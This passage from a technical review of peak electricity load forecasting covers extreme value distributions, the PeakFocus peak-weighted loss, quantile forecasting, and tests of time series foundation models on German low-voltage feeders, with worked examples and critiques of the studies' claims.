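The multi-resolution network had the lowest average error in predicting the hour of the peak, but some of its forecasts were of little practical use. In summer, the peak could come in the morning or the evening, and the network sometimes predicted an hour in between. If 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. are equally likely, a forecast of 1 p.m. minimizes the expected squared error, even though the peak never occurs then. The BigDEAL timing score discourages such forecasts, since 1 p.m. always receives a 10-point penalty, while either likely hour receives an average penalty of 5. Gilbert and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the peak as an event that happens exactly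 once a day and forecasting its probability for each half-hour.

EDF, the French electricity company, ran an internal contest on a similar task, with 46 teams forecasting the daily minimum and maximum of France's net load, which is demand minus renewable generation. *Forecasting Net Load in France*, by Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues, warns that training directly on extremes leaves fewer data points, and recommends the multi-resolution method. This recommendation is not independent, because Amara-Ouali and Goude worked on both projects. Among the contest's benchmarks, an additive model that forecast load, wind and solar power separately had an error of 4,929 MW on the final test (the RMSE for the minimum plus the RMSE for the maximum), compared with 8,304 MW for one that forecast net load in one step. The winning team used boosted trees and reached 2,747 MW.

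### A distribution for the largest value

An operator deciding how much capacity to hold needs to know how far the peak could exceed the forecast. Extreme value theory offers a distribution designed for maxima. Divide a record into blocks, such as days or years, and keep only the highest value in each. If a block contains many independent values from the same distribution, and its maximum settles into a stable pattern as the block grows, that pattern follows a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. The probability that the maximum is at or below y is

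G(y) = exp{−[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

wherever the expression in square brackets is positive. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes

G(y) = exp{−exp[−(y − μ)/σ]}

The distribution has three parameters:

- The location, μ, sets the general level. About 63% of block maxima are above it.
- The scale, σ, sets how widely the maxima spread.
- The shape, ξ, determines how quickly very high values become rare. A negative shape gives a fixed upper limit, while a positive shape gives a heavy tail, in which values far above the usual peak are less rare.

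The T-year return level is the value that the annual peak has a 1/T chance of exceeding in any one year. For a shape of zero, it is

y_T = μ − σ ln[−ln(1 − 1/T)]

Suppose a grid's annual peaks have a location of 100 GW, a scale of 3 GW and a shape of zero. The ten-year return level is 100 − 3 × ln(0.105), or about 106.8 GW. Load may exceed this level several times in a decade or not at all. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one exceedance in ten years is 65%.

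The shape matters much more for rarer events.

| Shape | Ten-year level | 100-year level | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 105.4 GW | 109.0 GW | 115 GW |
| 0 | 106.8 GW | 113.8 GW | None |
| 0.2 | 108.5 GW | 122.6 GW | None |

The three ten-year levels are within about 3 GW of each other, but the 100-year levels differ by almost 14 GW. Ordinary years contain little information about which shape is right.

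The theory also applies less well to daily peaks than it may seem to. Amara-Ouali and colleagues expected the GEV distribution to suit them, but it had the highest error among their additive models, 2.67% with daily inputs and 1.52% in the multi-resolution version. Only a few half-hours in a day come close to the peak, and their loads rise and fall together, so a day is far from a large set of independent values. However, these errors measure ordinary accuracy, and a distribution could do poorly on that but still describe rare peaks well.

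### Peaks of Dutch businesses and of the PJM grid

Shi, Cator and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Distributions of Peak Loads for Non-residential Customer Segments*, applied the GEV distribution to the annual peaks of large electricity customers in the Netherlands. They had data for 2022 to 2024 on three groups (government administration, financial holding companies and industry), with roughly 700 to 960 customers per group each year. Their model extends Velander's formula, which network companies have long used to estimate a customer's peak from annual consumption, E:

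peak at probability q = αE + β_q √E

The first term grows in proportion to consumption. The second grows more slowly because fluctuations within a larger customer's load partly cancel, much as they do across a group of homes. An earlier version needed 82 parameters, α and a separate β for each of 81 probabilities. Deriving every β from a GEV distribution reduced that number to four with almost no change in accuracy.

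All three groups had heavy tails. The estimated shape was 0.35 to 0.45 for government, 0.32 to 0.34 for financial holding companies and 0.13 to 0.17 for industry. The standard errors were 0.02 to 0.04, but they understate the uncertainty. When Shi and colleagues fitted the model only to probabilities between 10% and 90%, the shape for financial holding companies fell to between 0.12 and 0.19. With the same location and scale, a shape of 0.34 puts the 1-in-100 level about 1.8 times as far above the location as a shape of 0.12 does. A few unusual customers can therefore have a large effect on the estimated risk.

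The probabilities describe differences among customers, not among years. A 1-in-100 level here is one that about 1% of similar customers exceed in a given year. Estimating the level that a particular factory exceeds once a century would take a much longer record.

Yu and Tang faced this problem when they applied their GEV method to the PJM grid. They trained 50 decision trees on random samples of daily peaks from 2022 and 2023. Each tree divides the days into groups of at least 30 with similar conditions, fits a GEV distribution to each group, and chooses the divisions that make the observed peaks most probable. The final forecast averages the parameters from all 50 trees. PJM's own load forecast is one of the inputs, so the trees mainly have to learn how much the peak can differ from it.

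The predicted mean peak missed actual peaks in 2024 by an average of 2,814 MW, or 1.84% of the system's highest load. But Yu and Tang wanted enough capacity for demand to exceed it on only one day in ten years. Two years of training data contain an average of 0.2 such days, so the capacity estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail.

On simulated data, the method estimated very rare values better than a method based on quantiles. But those data came from GEV distributions, so the method's assumption was correct by design. The test year for PJM is not much stronger evidence, because even if the real risk were ten times the target, there would be a 37% chance of no exceedances in 2024.

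The 38% saving in capacity may also be too high. Yu and Tang compared their requirement with the capacity that cleared PJM's day-ahead market. That capacity also has to protect the grid against generator failures, while their calculation covers only uncertainty in demand.

### Beyond the record and when load is growing

Return levels become less certain the further they extend beyond the data. For the grid with a location of 100 GW and a scale of 3 GW, estimates from 20 years of annual peaks would have a standard error of about 1.6 GW for the ten-year level and about 2.7 GW for the 100-year level, assuming the shape is known to be zero. Estimating the shape as well would make them considerably less certain, especially the 100-year level.

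Amara-Ouali and colleagues say their method would not work for monthly or yearly peaks because there are too few to train on. Their five years of data contain 1,827 daily peaks but only five annual ones. Most daily peaks come from mild days, however, and may be of little use for predicting demand on the hottest or coldest day of the decade.

The basic method also assumes that the distribution stays the same over time. If new data centers, electric cars or heat pumps raise the location parameter by 1 GW a year, it will reach 105 GW after five years. The annual chance of demand exceeding 106.8 GW, the original ten-year level, then rises from 10% to about 43%.

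One solution is to let the location depend on the year, as in μ = μ₀ + μ₁ × year, but a straight line fitted to past growth may not predict how many data centers will open next. If PJM forecasts a load well above any in the training data, Yu and Tang's trees group that day with the highest past forecasts and give it a similar distribution. Fitting the GEV distribution to the forecast error instead would let the estimate rise with PJM's forecast, although the errors might also be larger on such a day.

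Past peaks can also become misleading in other ways. In one document, NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, raises concerns about estimates of the peak expected in one winter out of 20, because weather, technology and people's habits are changing. It also questions whether the winter peak will continue to fall between 5 and 6 p.m. If drivers charge their cars overnight, for example, the highest load could move to an hour that was never close to the peak in the historical data.

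## PeakFocus: giving peaks more weight in training

A model trained on daily maxima has only one target a day. A forecaster can instead keep every hour in the training data and give errors near the peaks more weight. PeakFocus, a neural network from May 2026, does this and also predicts when the peaks will come. *PeakFocus* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on squared error pushes networks toward overly smooth forecasts that miss the peaks.

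Some of that smoothness is correct, because the conditional mean varies less than load, and the difference grows as the forecast looks further ahead. *Expectations vs. Realities* (2026) describes this as a structural property of forecasting under uncertainty, independent of the model or training procedure. Giving peaks more weight can fix a network's forecast only if that forecast is smoother than the conditional mean.

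### Why a network can be too smooth

A record with few very hot days gives a noisy estimate of load on such days, which could be too high or too low. It tends to be too low if training also shrinks the model's estimates toward typical load, a common way to avoid fitting noise. Suppose load is 30 GW higher on very hot days, and training adds a penalty of twice the square of this estimated effect to the sum of squared errors. With n hot days, the estimated rise averages

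30 × n / (n + 2) GW

That is 21.4 GW with five hot days and 28.8 GW with 50. The same penalty removes 29% of the effect with five days and 4% with 50, so shrinkage removes the largest share of the effect when there are few examples.

Stopping the training early can have a similar effect. In a simple linear model that starts from the average load and has uncorrelated inputs, the share of a pattern learned after t steps is

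1 − (1 − ηv)^t

where η is the step size and v is the variance of the input that carries the pattern. With η = 0.1, the model learns over 99% of a pattern with v = 1 in 50 steps, but only 22% of one with v = 0.05. An input that matters on only a few days a year has a low variance, so its effect is among the last things the model learns.

Neural networks also tend to fit slow variation before fast variation, which is called spectral bias. *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that slow patterns have larger eigenvalues, which set the speed of learning much as v does here. A network that has learned the slow daily cycle but not the faster variation will round off a sharp evening peak.

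*FreIE* (Sun, Ling and colleagues, 2025) looked for this bias in ten forecasting models, using hourly data from an electricity transformer. Nine had larger errors in the fastest half of the frequencies than in the slowest tenth. However, fast variation is harder to predict, so even a model that predicted the conditional mean perfectly could show the same pattern. The tenth model, TimesNet, had by far the lowest error at high frequencies but only the fourth-lowest squared error overall.

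The design of a network can also favor slow variation. Many foundation models read a series in patches of several values. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, gave two versions of the model Chronos-Bolt an artificial signal with a slow and a fast component. The version that read 16 values at a time largely failed to reproduce the fast component, unlike the version that read one value at a time.

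There is little direct evidence from load data. The transformer readings give some support for spectral bias, but that test does not distinguish slow learning from unpredictability. Shrinkage, early stopping and scarce peaks are also plausible causes. A forecaster could test each by changing it alone and checking whether load still exceeds the forecast on days with high forecasts.

### How PeakFocus works

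PeakFocus receives one week of hourly load, along with calendar information for that week and for the period ahead. It forecasts the next 336 or 720 hours, which is two weeks or 30 days. It has no weather data, so much of the height of a future peak is unpredictable from its inputs. The method has five steps:

1. Label the peaks in the training data. A standard peak-finding program marks an hour as a peak if load is at a local maximum and no higher value follows within a few hours.
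2. Encode the past week. A small network turns it into a set of numbers for each future hour.
3. Estimate the timing. A part of the network called the timing head averages these numbers over neighboring hours to get a coarser view, then combines the coarse and fine views. The coarse view helps it ignore small bumps, and the fine view helps it place the peak in the right hour. Its output is the probability of a peak in each hour.
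4. Forecast the load. The decoder, which produces the load forecast, also receives the timing head's internal values. It can therefore treat a likely peak hour differently from its neighbors.
5. Calculate the loss and adjust the whole network. The loss has separate terms for load in all hours, load near peaks and the timing of peaks.

The training program uses a soft mask to decide which hours count as near a peak. For hour t and a labeled peak at hour k, the mask is

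W_t = exp(−(t − k)² / 2) if |t − k| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The mask is 1 at the peak, 0.61 an hour before or after it, and 0 elsewhere, so a forecast peak that is one hour off gets partial credit in training. If two peaks are close together, the larger mask value applies.

The full loss is

L = 0.2 × mean[(ŷ_t − y_t)²] + 0.4 × mean[W_t²(ŷ_t − y_t)²] + 0.4 × C

where C is the average cross-entropy between the timing probability p_t and the mask:

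C = −mean[W_t ln p_t + (1 − W_t) ln(1 − p_t)]

Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. Together, the two load terms give each hour a weight of 0.2 + 0.4W_t². This weight is 0.6 at a peak, 0.35 an hour away and 0.2 elsewhere, so an error at a peak counts three times as much as the same error in an ordinary hour.

These peaks are much more common than the extreme days that worry grid operators. One of the two test datasets has 2,944 labeled peaks in 41,476 hours, or about 1.7 a day, and the evening high on a mild Sunday gets the same extra weight as the highest load of the year.

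### What the extra weight does

Write w for the weight on an observation and f for the forecast. For given inputs x, training minimizes

E[w(Y − f)² | x]

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives E[w(Y − f) | x] = 0, so the best forecast is

f = E[wY | x] / E[w | x]

Gneiting proved more generally that weighting a score by the outcome has the same effect as changing the probabilities of the outcomes.

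Suppose that, given everything the forecaster knows, load will be 100 GW with a probability of 90% and 130 GW with a probability of 10%. The conditional mean is 103 GW. With triple weight on the peak, the forecast becomes

(0.9 × 1 × 100 + 0.1 × 3 × 130) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) = 129 / 1.2 = 107.5 GW

The network now forecasts as if the peak had a 25% chance of occurring. Including each peak three times in the training data, a simple form of oversampling, would have the same effect.

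| Weight on the peak | Forecast (GW) | Shortfall when load is 130 GW | Excess when load is 100 GW | RMSE (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103.0 | 27.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 107.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 115.8 | 14.2 | 15.8 | 15.6 |

The shortfall at the peak shrinks, but the forecast is now too high on average, by 4.5 GW with triple weight. In general, the bias is

Cov(w, Y | x) / E[w | x]

The bias is zero if the inputs determine the weight. If the calendar makes it certain that the peak will come at 6 p.m., every possible load at 6 p.m. has the same weight, and the weights cancel. Giving more weight to hours that are forecast to be hot adds no bias for the same reason. Such weights still affect which errors an imperfect network reduces most. PeakFocus bases its weights on peaks that analysts can identify only afterwards, so its bias depends on how predictable the timing of those peaks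 is.

Weighting can also offset a real fault, but the right weight depends on the size of the fault. Suppose shrinkage moves the network's forecast only halfway from 100 GW to its target, so that it forecasts 101.5 GW instead of 103 GW. A weight of 2.25 on the peak would raise the target to 106 GW and the forecast to 103 GW. A weight of 3 would overshoot slightly, to 103.75 GW.

### Results on two datasets

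Yu, Zhu and colleagues tested PeakFocus on two hourly series. ELC is a public record of consumer electricity use with irregular, noisy peaks. WLEL comes from a regional grid, has more regular peaks, and covers January 2021 to September 2025, with about the last year reserved for testing. A confidentiality agreement prevents the release of the raw WLEL data, so outsiders cannot repeat that test.

The timing score, F1, combines precision, the share of forecast peaks that were real, with recall, the share of real peaks that the model found:

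F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table compares PeakFocus with some of the strongest competing models, including a Transformer (the type of network behind most language models), STID, TimeMixer and SegRNN, which are also neural networks. A forecast peak counts as correct if it falls within an hour of a real one. Errors are calculated on the study's scaled load values.

| Data and horizon | Model | Timing F1 | Squared error at matched peaks | Squared error in all hours |
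|---|---|---|---|---|
| WLEL, 336 hours | PeakFocus | 0.756 | 0.264 | 0.221 |
| | Transformer | 0.708 | 0.311 | 0.260 |
| WLEL, 720 hours | PeakFocus | 0.759 | 0.317 | 0.262 |
| | Transformer | 0.721 | 0.402 | 0.347 |
| ELC, 336 hours | PeakFocus | 0.747 | 0.969 | 0.443 |
| | TimeMixer | 0.711 | 0.850 | 0.344 |
| | STID | 0.377 | 0.579 | 0.359 |
| ELC, 720 hours | PeakFocus | 0.731 | 1.221 | 0.641 |
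| | SegRNN | 0.724 | 0.793 | 0.409 |

PeakFocus was best on all three measures for the regional grid. On ELC, it had the best timing by a small margin but was much less accurate about peak size, and at the 720-hour horizon its error at matched peaks was the highest of the nine models. According to the paper's abstract, PeakFocus improves estimates of both timing and size on both datasets, but the size claim holds only for the regional grid.

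The comparison of errors in peak size is also uneven, because each model is scored only on the peaks it located. On ELC at 336 hours, STID found 37% of the real peaks and PeakFocus found 72%, so STID may have had an easier set of peaks to estimate. SegRNN at 720 hours is a fairer comparison, since both it and PeakFocus found about 71% of the peaks. PeakFocus's squared error was 54% higher than SegRNN's in that test.

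Yu, Zhu and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of PeakFocus one at a time. Without the timing information in the decoder, F1 stayed about the same but the size error rose on both datasets, which is good evidence that this information helps. Replacing the timing head with a simple layer cut F1 by about 13% on the regional grid. A hard mask, which gives no partial credit to neighboring hours, reduced F1 to almost zero on ELC.

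Training on squared error alone caused the largest change, cutting timing F1 by over 40% on the regional grid. This is weaker evidence against squared error than the size of the drop suggests, because squared error on load provides no training signal to the last layer of the timing head. If the model still used that layer to locate peaks, it was bound to do badly. The test also removed the peak weighting and the timing term together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

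Another test suggests that the weighting itself matters little. Yu, Zhu and colleagues tried four settings of the loss, in which an error at a peak counted between 1.3 and 4 times as much as one in an ordinary hour. Timing F1 and a combined score for timing and size were similar in all four. The main comparison doesn't show whether the weighting helps, because seven of the eight other models also used the three-part loss.

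The paper's direct evidence of underestimation is a single two-week sample from the regional grid. In that sample, PatchTST, another Transformer, "systematically underestimates" peaks by an average of 0.80 on the scaled load values. It located only seven of the 13 peaks, while PeakFocus located 12. The paper attributes the underestimation to squared error, but PatchTST was one of the seven rivals trained on the three-part loss in the main comparison. If the sample comes from that version, peak weighting did not prevent the underestimation. The scores for the full test period do not show whether forecasts were too high or too low, so they can't confirm that PatchTST usually underestimates peaks or that PeakFocus does not.

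### Earlier ways to emphasize extremes

Long before PeakFocus, researchers were adjusting training for rare values in work known as imbalanced regression. *Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications* (2025) sorts the methods into four groups: those that create extra examples of rare values, those that give rare values more weight in the loss, those that smooth the estimated frequency of each value, and those that adjust the network's internal representation so that rare cases remain distinct from common ones.

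SMOTER is an early oversampling method from 2013. *Hybrid Imbalanced Regression Through Unified Data-Level and Algorithm-Level Balancing* (2026) explains that it uses a relevance function to pick out rare and often extreme values. SMOTER then creates artificial examples between neighboring real ones. For load, this could fill gaps between recorded heat waves. But an artificial day between two real ones can't be hotter than both, so the method adds no information about weather more extreme than any on record. It also makes high load more common in training than in reality, which biases forecasts upward, as weighting does.

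Extreme value loss, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a network to recognize whether an extreme event will occur. *Distributed Learning and its Application for Time-Series Prediction* (2021) describes how it increases the penalty for treating an extreme event as normal or for recognizing it with little confidence. If the network gives an extreme event a probability of u, the penalty when the event occurs is

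−β₀(1 − u/γ)^γ ln u

Here β₀ is the share of ordinary events in the data, and γ is a setting that comes from extreme value theory. When no extreme event occurs, the penalty uses the share of extreme events instead. If 5% of hours are extreme, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, a ratio of 19 to 1. Leaving aside the factor with γ, the prediction that minimizes the expected penalty for an hour with a 5% chance of an extreme event is 50%. This makes the network more likely to flag a possible peak, but the operator can't read its output as a probability without correcting for the weights.

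A different approach is to train separate models for ordinary and extreme values. *An Extreme-Adaptive Time Series Prediction Model Based on Probability-Enhanced LSTM Neural Networks* (2022) does this for reservoir levels in California, with a classifier that chooses between the two models. It beat earlier methods on more than 31 years of data. But for load, the extreme model has few days to learn from. *xTime* (2025) tries to reduce this problem by passing on what a model has learned from moderately high values, which are more common.

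Seq2Peak is closer to PeakFocus. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Learning in Peak-Hour Series Forecasting*, started from an hourly forecast and added a step that takes the maximum of every 24 hours. The loss combines the two:

L = α × (hourly squared error) + (1 − α) × (squared error of the daily maximum)

The best value of α was around 0.5. Training on daily maxima alone worked poorly on new data.

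The second term reduces the shortfall from taking the highest of several hourly averages. In the earlier example, four hours each average 100 GW and the expected peak is 103.1 GW. With α = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the network raises its forecast for one of those hours to about 103 GW. The peak forecast is then almost right on average, but that hour's forecast is about 3 GW too high. This adds little to the loss because the hourly error is an average over 24 hours.

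Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 37.7% across four datasets from energy and traffic. Much of it probably came from the method's separate normalization of each hour of the day rather than from the peak loss. For a Transformer forecasting five days of peaks, the peak loss alone cut squared error from 2.285 to 2.138, and the normalization alone cut it to 0.423. With DLinear, a simpler linear model, each change cut the error by about 13%.

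Seq2Peak did poorly in the PeakFocus tests, with a timing F1 of 0.385 on the regional grid at 336 hours. The definition of a peak may be part of the reason, because a method that predicts one maximum a day can find at most about 59% of the peaks in a record that averages 1.7 a day.

### Recent comparisons on load data

*Reliable Grid Forecasting* compared squared error with a quantile loss for training networks to forecast day-ahead load in California. The quantile loss trained each network to predict the median and two outer quantiles, giving each outer quantile four times the weight of the median. Another version also penalized median forecasts that were too high on average or too often. In the table, the reserve is the margin above the forecast that would have covered load 99.5% of the time, and a positive average error means the forecasts were too high on average.

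| Network | Training | MAPE | Reserve | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | Squared error | 9.34% | 28.7% | +109 MW |
| | Quantiles | 10.08% | 13.8% | +1,862 MW |
| | Quantiles with limits | 5.04% | 15.2% | +456 MW |
| S-Mamba | Squared error | 4.42% | 16.3% | +244 MW |
| | Quantiles | 3.63% | 13.7% | +405 MW |
| | Quantiles with limits | 3.86% | 12.8% | +508 MW |
| PowerMamba | Squared error | 3.95% | 12.9% | +371 MW |
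| | Quantiles | 4.19% | 13.7% | +480 MW |
| | Quantiles with limits | 9.01% | 7.4% | +2,027 MW |

The effect of changing the loss depended on the network. For iTransformer, the quantile loss halved the reserve, but largely by raising the whole forecast, which the paper calls "fake safety". S-Mamba improved in both accuracy and reserve, with a smaller increase in bias. PowerMamba got slightly worse, and the limits meant to prevent inflated forecasts instead made its forecasts much higher.

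The networks trained on squared error already made forecasts that were slightly too high on average. These averages cover all hours, so the networks may still have underestimated the peaks. The quantile versions started from networks that had been trained with weather data, so some of their gains may come from extra training.

Adding weather data had a larger and more consistent effect. In a separate test, it cut PowerMamba's average error 24 hours ahead from 7.31% to 3.68%, and all five networks that received it became more accurate.

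*Enhancing peak electricity demand forecasting for commercial buildings* (Nygård, Grøtan and colleagues, 2025) uses two alternatives to ordinary squared error. The first gives more weight to periods of high demand. The second is a likelihood loss, which trains the model to estimate the uncertainty of its forecast as well. If the likelihood assumes a normal distribution, the central forecast is still the conditional mean, and a building manager can add a safety margin separately.

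Some building forecasters do the opposite and reduce the influence of peaks. *An End-to-end Building Load Forecasting Framework with Patch-based Information Fusion Network* (2026) softens the penalty for large errors because sudden spikes can make training unstable. Its loss blends two formulas:

e² / (1 + (e/c)²) and ln(1 + |e|/c)

where e is the error and c sets the scale. The first stops growing once errors are well above c, and the second grows only slowly. In the example with a 10% chance of 130 GW, setting c to 10 GW puts the best forecast under either formula at almost exactly 100 GW, below the conditional mean of 103. Training may be more stable, but the forecast almost ignores the possible peak.

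Forecasters can also raise a forecast without changing the training by choosing a higher quantile, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues did with Chronos-2. On validation data from British substations, moving from the 65% to the 70% quantile cut the error at high demand by 7.0%. But it also raised the overall error, which eliminated the model's 6.8% lead over the best model outside the Chronos family.

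## Two hundred German low-voltage feeders: forecasting a range instead of one value

A quantile forecast can protect against high load, but the right quantile depends on how much worse it is to forecast too low than too high. Low-voltage feeders are a demanding test of such forecasts because their load is hard to predict and too much current can blow the line's fuse.

### Pinball loss and the choice of quantile

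A model learns to forecast a quantile if training minimizes pinball loss instead of squared error. For an actual load y, a forecast q and a target probability τ, the loss is

τ × (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y < q

For τ = 0.95, a forecast that is 10 kW too low has a loss of 9.5, and one that is 10 kW too high has a loss of 0.5.

To see why this produces a quantile, raise the forecast by a small step. The loss falls by τ times the step if load is above the forecast and rises by (1 − τ) times the step if load is below it. The expected loss is lowest when the two effects balance:

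τ × P(Y > q) = (1 − τ) × P(Y < q)

If load varies continuously, the two probabilities add up to 1, so P(Y < q) = τ. With τ = 0.95, load stays below the best forecast 95% of the time. With τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, and the best forecast is the median.

The same argument turns costs into a quantile. If each kilowatt of shortfall costs c_s and each kilowatt of excess costs c_e, the cheapest forecast is the quantile with

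τ = c_s / (c_s + c_e)

If a shortfall costs 19 times as much as an excess, τ is 19/20, so the operator should plan for the 95% quantile. On the invented grid from the worked example, that quantile is 5.2 GW above the conditional mean. If one unit is the cost of 1 GW of excess, planning for the mean would cost an average of 25.2 units a day, compared with 6.5 for the 95% quantile.

A cost ratio of 70 to 1 would require forecasting the 98.6% quantile. Only 1.4% of past loads would lie above such a forecast, so a model would have little data to learn it from. The formula also assumes that cost grows in proportion to the size of the miss, which is doubtful if a small overload does no harm and a larger one cuts off power to a street.

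Quantiles are easier to convert between scales than means because, as Gneiting notes, applying an increasing transformation to a variable transforms its quantiles in the same way. If a model forecasts the 95% quantile of log load, converting it back to kilowatts gives the 95% quantile of load, without the correction that a mean would need.

### Nine models on 200 feeders

*Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tests quantile forecasts on 200 feeders in southwestern Germany. The team works at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Netze BW, a local network operator. The average feeder supplies 36 homes and two or three businesses. Many customers have solar panels, so power sometimes flows from the feeder back into the grid.

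Every four days, each model forecast the next four days in 15-minute steps. It gave a central forecast along with the 5% and 95% quantiles, between which 90% of actual loads should fall. The test ran from April 2024 to March 2025.

The three foundation models, Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt and TabPFN-TS, received the past two weeks of load but were not trained on the feeders, although Chronos-Bolt needed a separate tree model to use the weather data. The feeder data became public only after all three models were released, so their pretraining could not have included it. The six baselines were an average of the same weekday in the past four weeks, two boosted-tree models and three neural networks. All but the four-week average were trained on a year of data from 160 of the feeders.

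The table gives results for the median feeder. A quarter-hour counts as a consumption peak if average load over an hour exceeds 40% of the feeder's maximum.

| Model | Average absolute error, all times | Average absolute error, consumption peaks | Coverage, all times | Coverage, consumption peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 3.84 kW | 7.30 kW | 90% | 79% |
| TabPFN-TS | 4.14 kW | 7.43 kW | 93% | 81% |
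| Chronos-Bolt | 4.11 kW | 8.00 kW | 62% | 43% |
| Boosted trees with past load | 4.18 kW | 7.93 kW | 81% | 67% |
| Boosted trees without past load | 5.02 kW | 9.74 kW | 83% | 66% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 4.67 kW | 9.58 kW | 92% | 75% |
| PatchTST | 5.58 kW | 8.88 kW | 81% | 62% |
| Temporal fusion transformer | 5.77 kW | 9.64 kW | 80% | 69% |
| Four-week average | 5.32 kW | 8.38 kW | 58% | 49% |

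Chronos-2 had the lowest error both overall and at peaks. At peaks its error was 90% larger, but its intervals were only 24% wider, at 20.3 kW compared with 16.3 kW. Coverage fell at peaks for every model.

The four-week average has low coverage because its interval runs from the lowest to the highest of four past values. A fifth value from the same distribution has a 60% chance of falling within that interval, which is close to the measured coverage of 58%.

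Chronos-Bolt had the second-lowest average error, but its intervals were only 8.7 kW wide and missed 38% of actual loads. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) found a similar trade-off among six foundation models on energy, traffic and financial data. Models that read a series in patches were accurate, but their stated probabilities became less reliable at long horizons. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) found more favorable results at a shorter horizon. In day-ahead forecasts of solar, wind and load, a Chronos model gave more reliable probabilities than a conventional neural network, which was overconfident.

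### How far coverage should fall at peaks

Some of the drop in coverage comes from selecting quarter-hours by their actual load, the practice behind the forecaster's dilemma. On the invented grid, the correct 90% interval contains the actual load on only 82% of days when that load is at least 120 GW, compared with 90% of days when the *forecast* is at least 120 GW.

A similar calculation gives a rough benchmark for the feeders. Consumption peaks made up about 16% of all quarter-hours, and Chronos-2's central forecast explained 57% of the variance in load on the median feeder. If loads and errors were normally distributed, a perfectly calibrated forecast with that accuracy would cover about 79% of the highest 16% of loads, which matches the 79% of peaks that Chronos-2 covered.

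Real feeder loads are not normally distributed, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the match means that a drop in coverage from 90% to 79% is not evidence of a fault in the model. Chronos-Bolt and most of the baselines are faulty because their coverage was too low even over all times.

Grouping the quarter-hours by forecast would give a fairer check of coverage. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) recommends this for average sales forecasts. Counting misses above and below the interval separately would also help, since only loads above the upper quantile risk blowing the fuse.

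### An overload measure based on fuses

A fuse can carry a moderate overload for an hour but melts within seconds if the current is high enough. Its time-current curve shows how long it lasts at each current. Kaas and colleagues use this curve to turn a load forecast into a yes-or-no warning:

1. Choose a duration and the current that would melt the fuse in that time.
2. Convert the current to power. For a three-phase German feeder, power is 3 × 230 volts × current, so 250 amperes corresponds to 172.5 kW.
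3. Average the actual load and the forecast over a moving window of the chosen duration.
4. Mark each quarter-hour in which either average exceeds the threshold, and compare the two sets of marks.

Kaas and colleagues score these warnings by precision and recall. Low precision means the operator often pays customers to cut their load, or restricts them, unnecessarily. Low recall means overloads arrive without warning. On one illustrative day, the forecast correctly marked 12 quarter-hours, missed 17 and raised eight false alarms. Its precision was 0.60, its recall 0.41 and its F1 score 0.49.

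Real overloads were too rare to test, so Kaas and colleagues used a one-hour window and set the threshold at 40% of each feeder's maximum. An average feeder passed this level in 5,470 quarter-hours a year, or almost four hours a day. The scores therefore measure performance in ordinary busy periods and could be quite different for loads that endanger a fuse.

An operator can issue warnings from the central forecast or from the 95% quantile. The precision and recall in the table below are from the study, and the last two columns convert them into quarter-hours per feeder over the year.

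| Forecast | Precision | Recall | F1 | Missed peaks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, central | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 1,557 | 1,057 |
| Chronos-2, 95% quantile | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 105 | 8,621 |
| Chronos-Bolt, 95% quantile | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 539 | 4,221 |

With the central forecast, Chronos-2 had the best F1 score for consumption peaks, 0.75. With the upper quantile, its score fell to 0.55, and Chronos-Bolt had the best score, 0.67. Switching Chronos-2 from the central forecast to the upper quantile caught 1,452 more peak quarter-hours but added 7,564 false alarms, about five for each extra quarter-hour caught.

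Chronos-2's upper quantile has the lower F1 score, but it becomes the better choice once a missed peak costs more than about 5.2 times as much as a false alarm. F1 gives both errors the same weight. If a missed peak costs 19 times as much, an operator should act whenever the chance of a peak exceeds 5%, which is the same as acting whenever the 95% quantile exceeds the threshold. At that cost ratio, the errors of Chronos-2's upper quantile would cost about a third as much as those of its central forecast, and less than the upper-quantile errors of any other model in the study, including Chronos-Bolt. Chronos-Bolt's F1 score is inflated because its "95%" quantile is too low and therefore raises fewer false alarms.

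Averaging the quantiles over an hour also adds some false alarms. The load rarely reaches its upper limit in all four quarter-hours, so the average of four 95% quantiles is usually higher than the 95% quantile of the hour's average load. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between any two quarter-hours, the margin above the central forecast is 26% too large. Forecasting the hourly average directly, which Kaas and colleagues suggest for future work, would avoid this overestimate.

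### Weather that a forecaster would not have

The weather inputs came from forecasts made only one to three hours ahead, even for the fourth day. A real four-day load forecast would have to use much less accurate weather forecasts.

Removing the weather and calendar inputs raised Chronos-2's average error from 3.84 to 4.81 kW. Most of the increase was at midday, when sunshine determines how much power flows back into the grid. For these reverse flows, the F1 score of the central forecast fell from 0.78 to 0.57. For consumption peaks, it fell only from 0.75 to 0.72, and coverage fell from 79% to 77%. The results for consumption peaks therefore depend less on unrealistic weather inputs than the overall error does.

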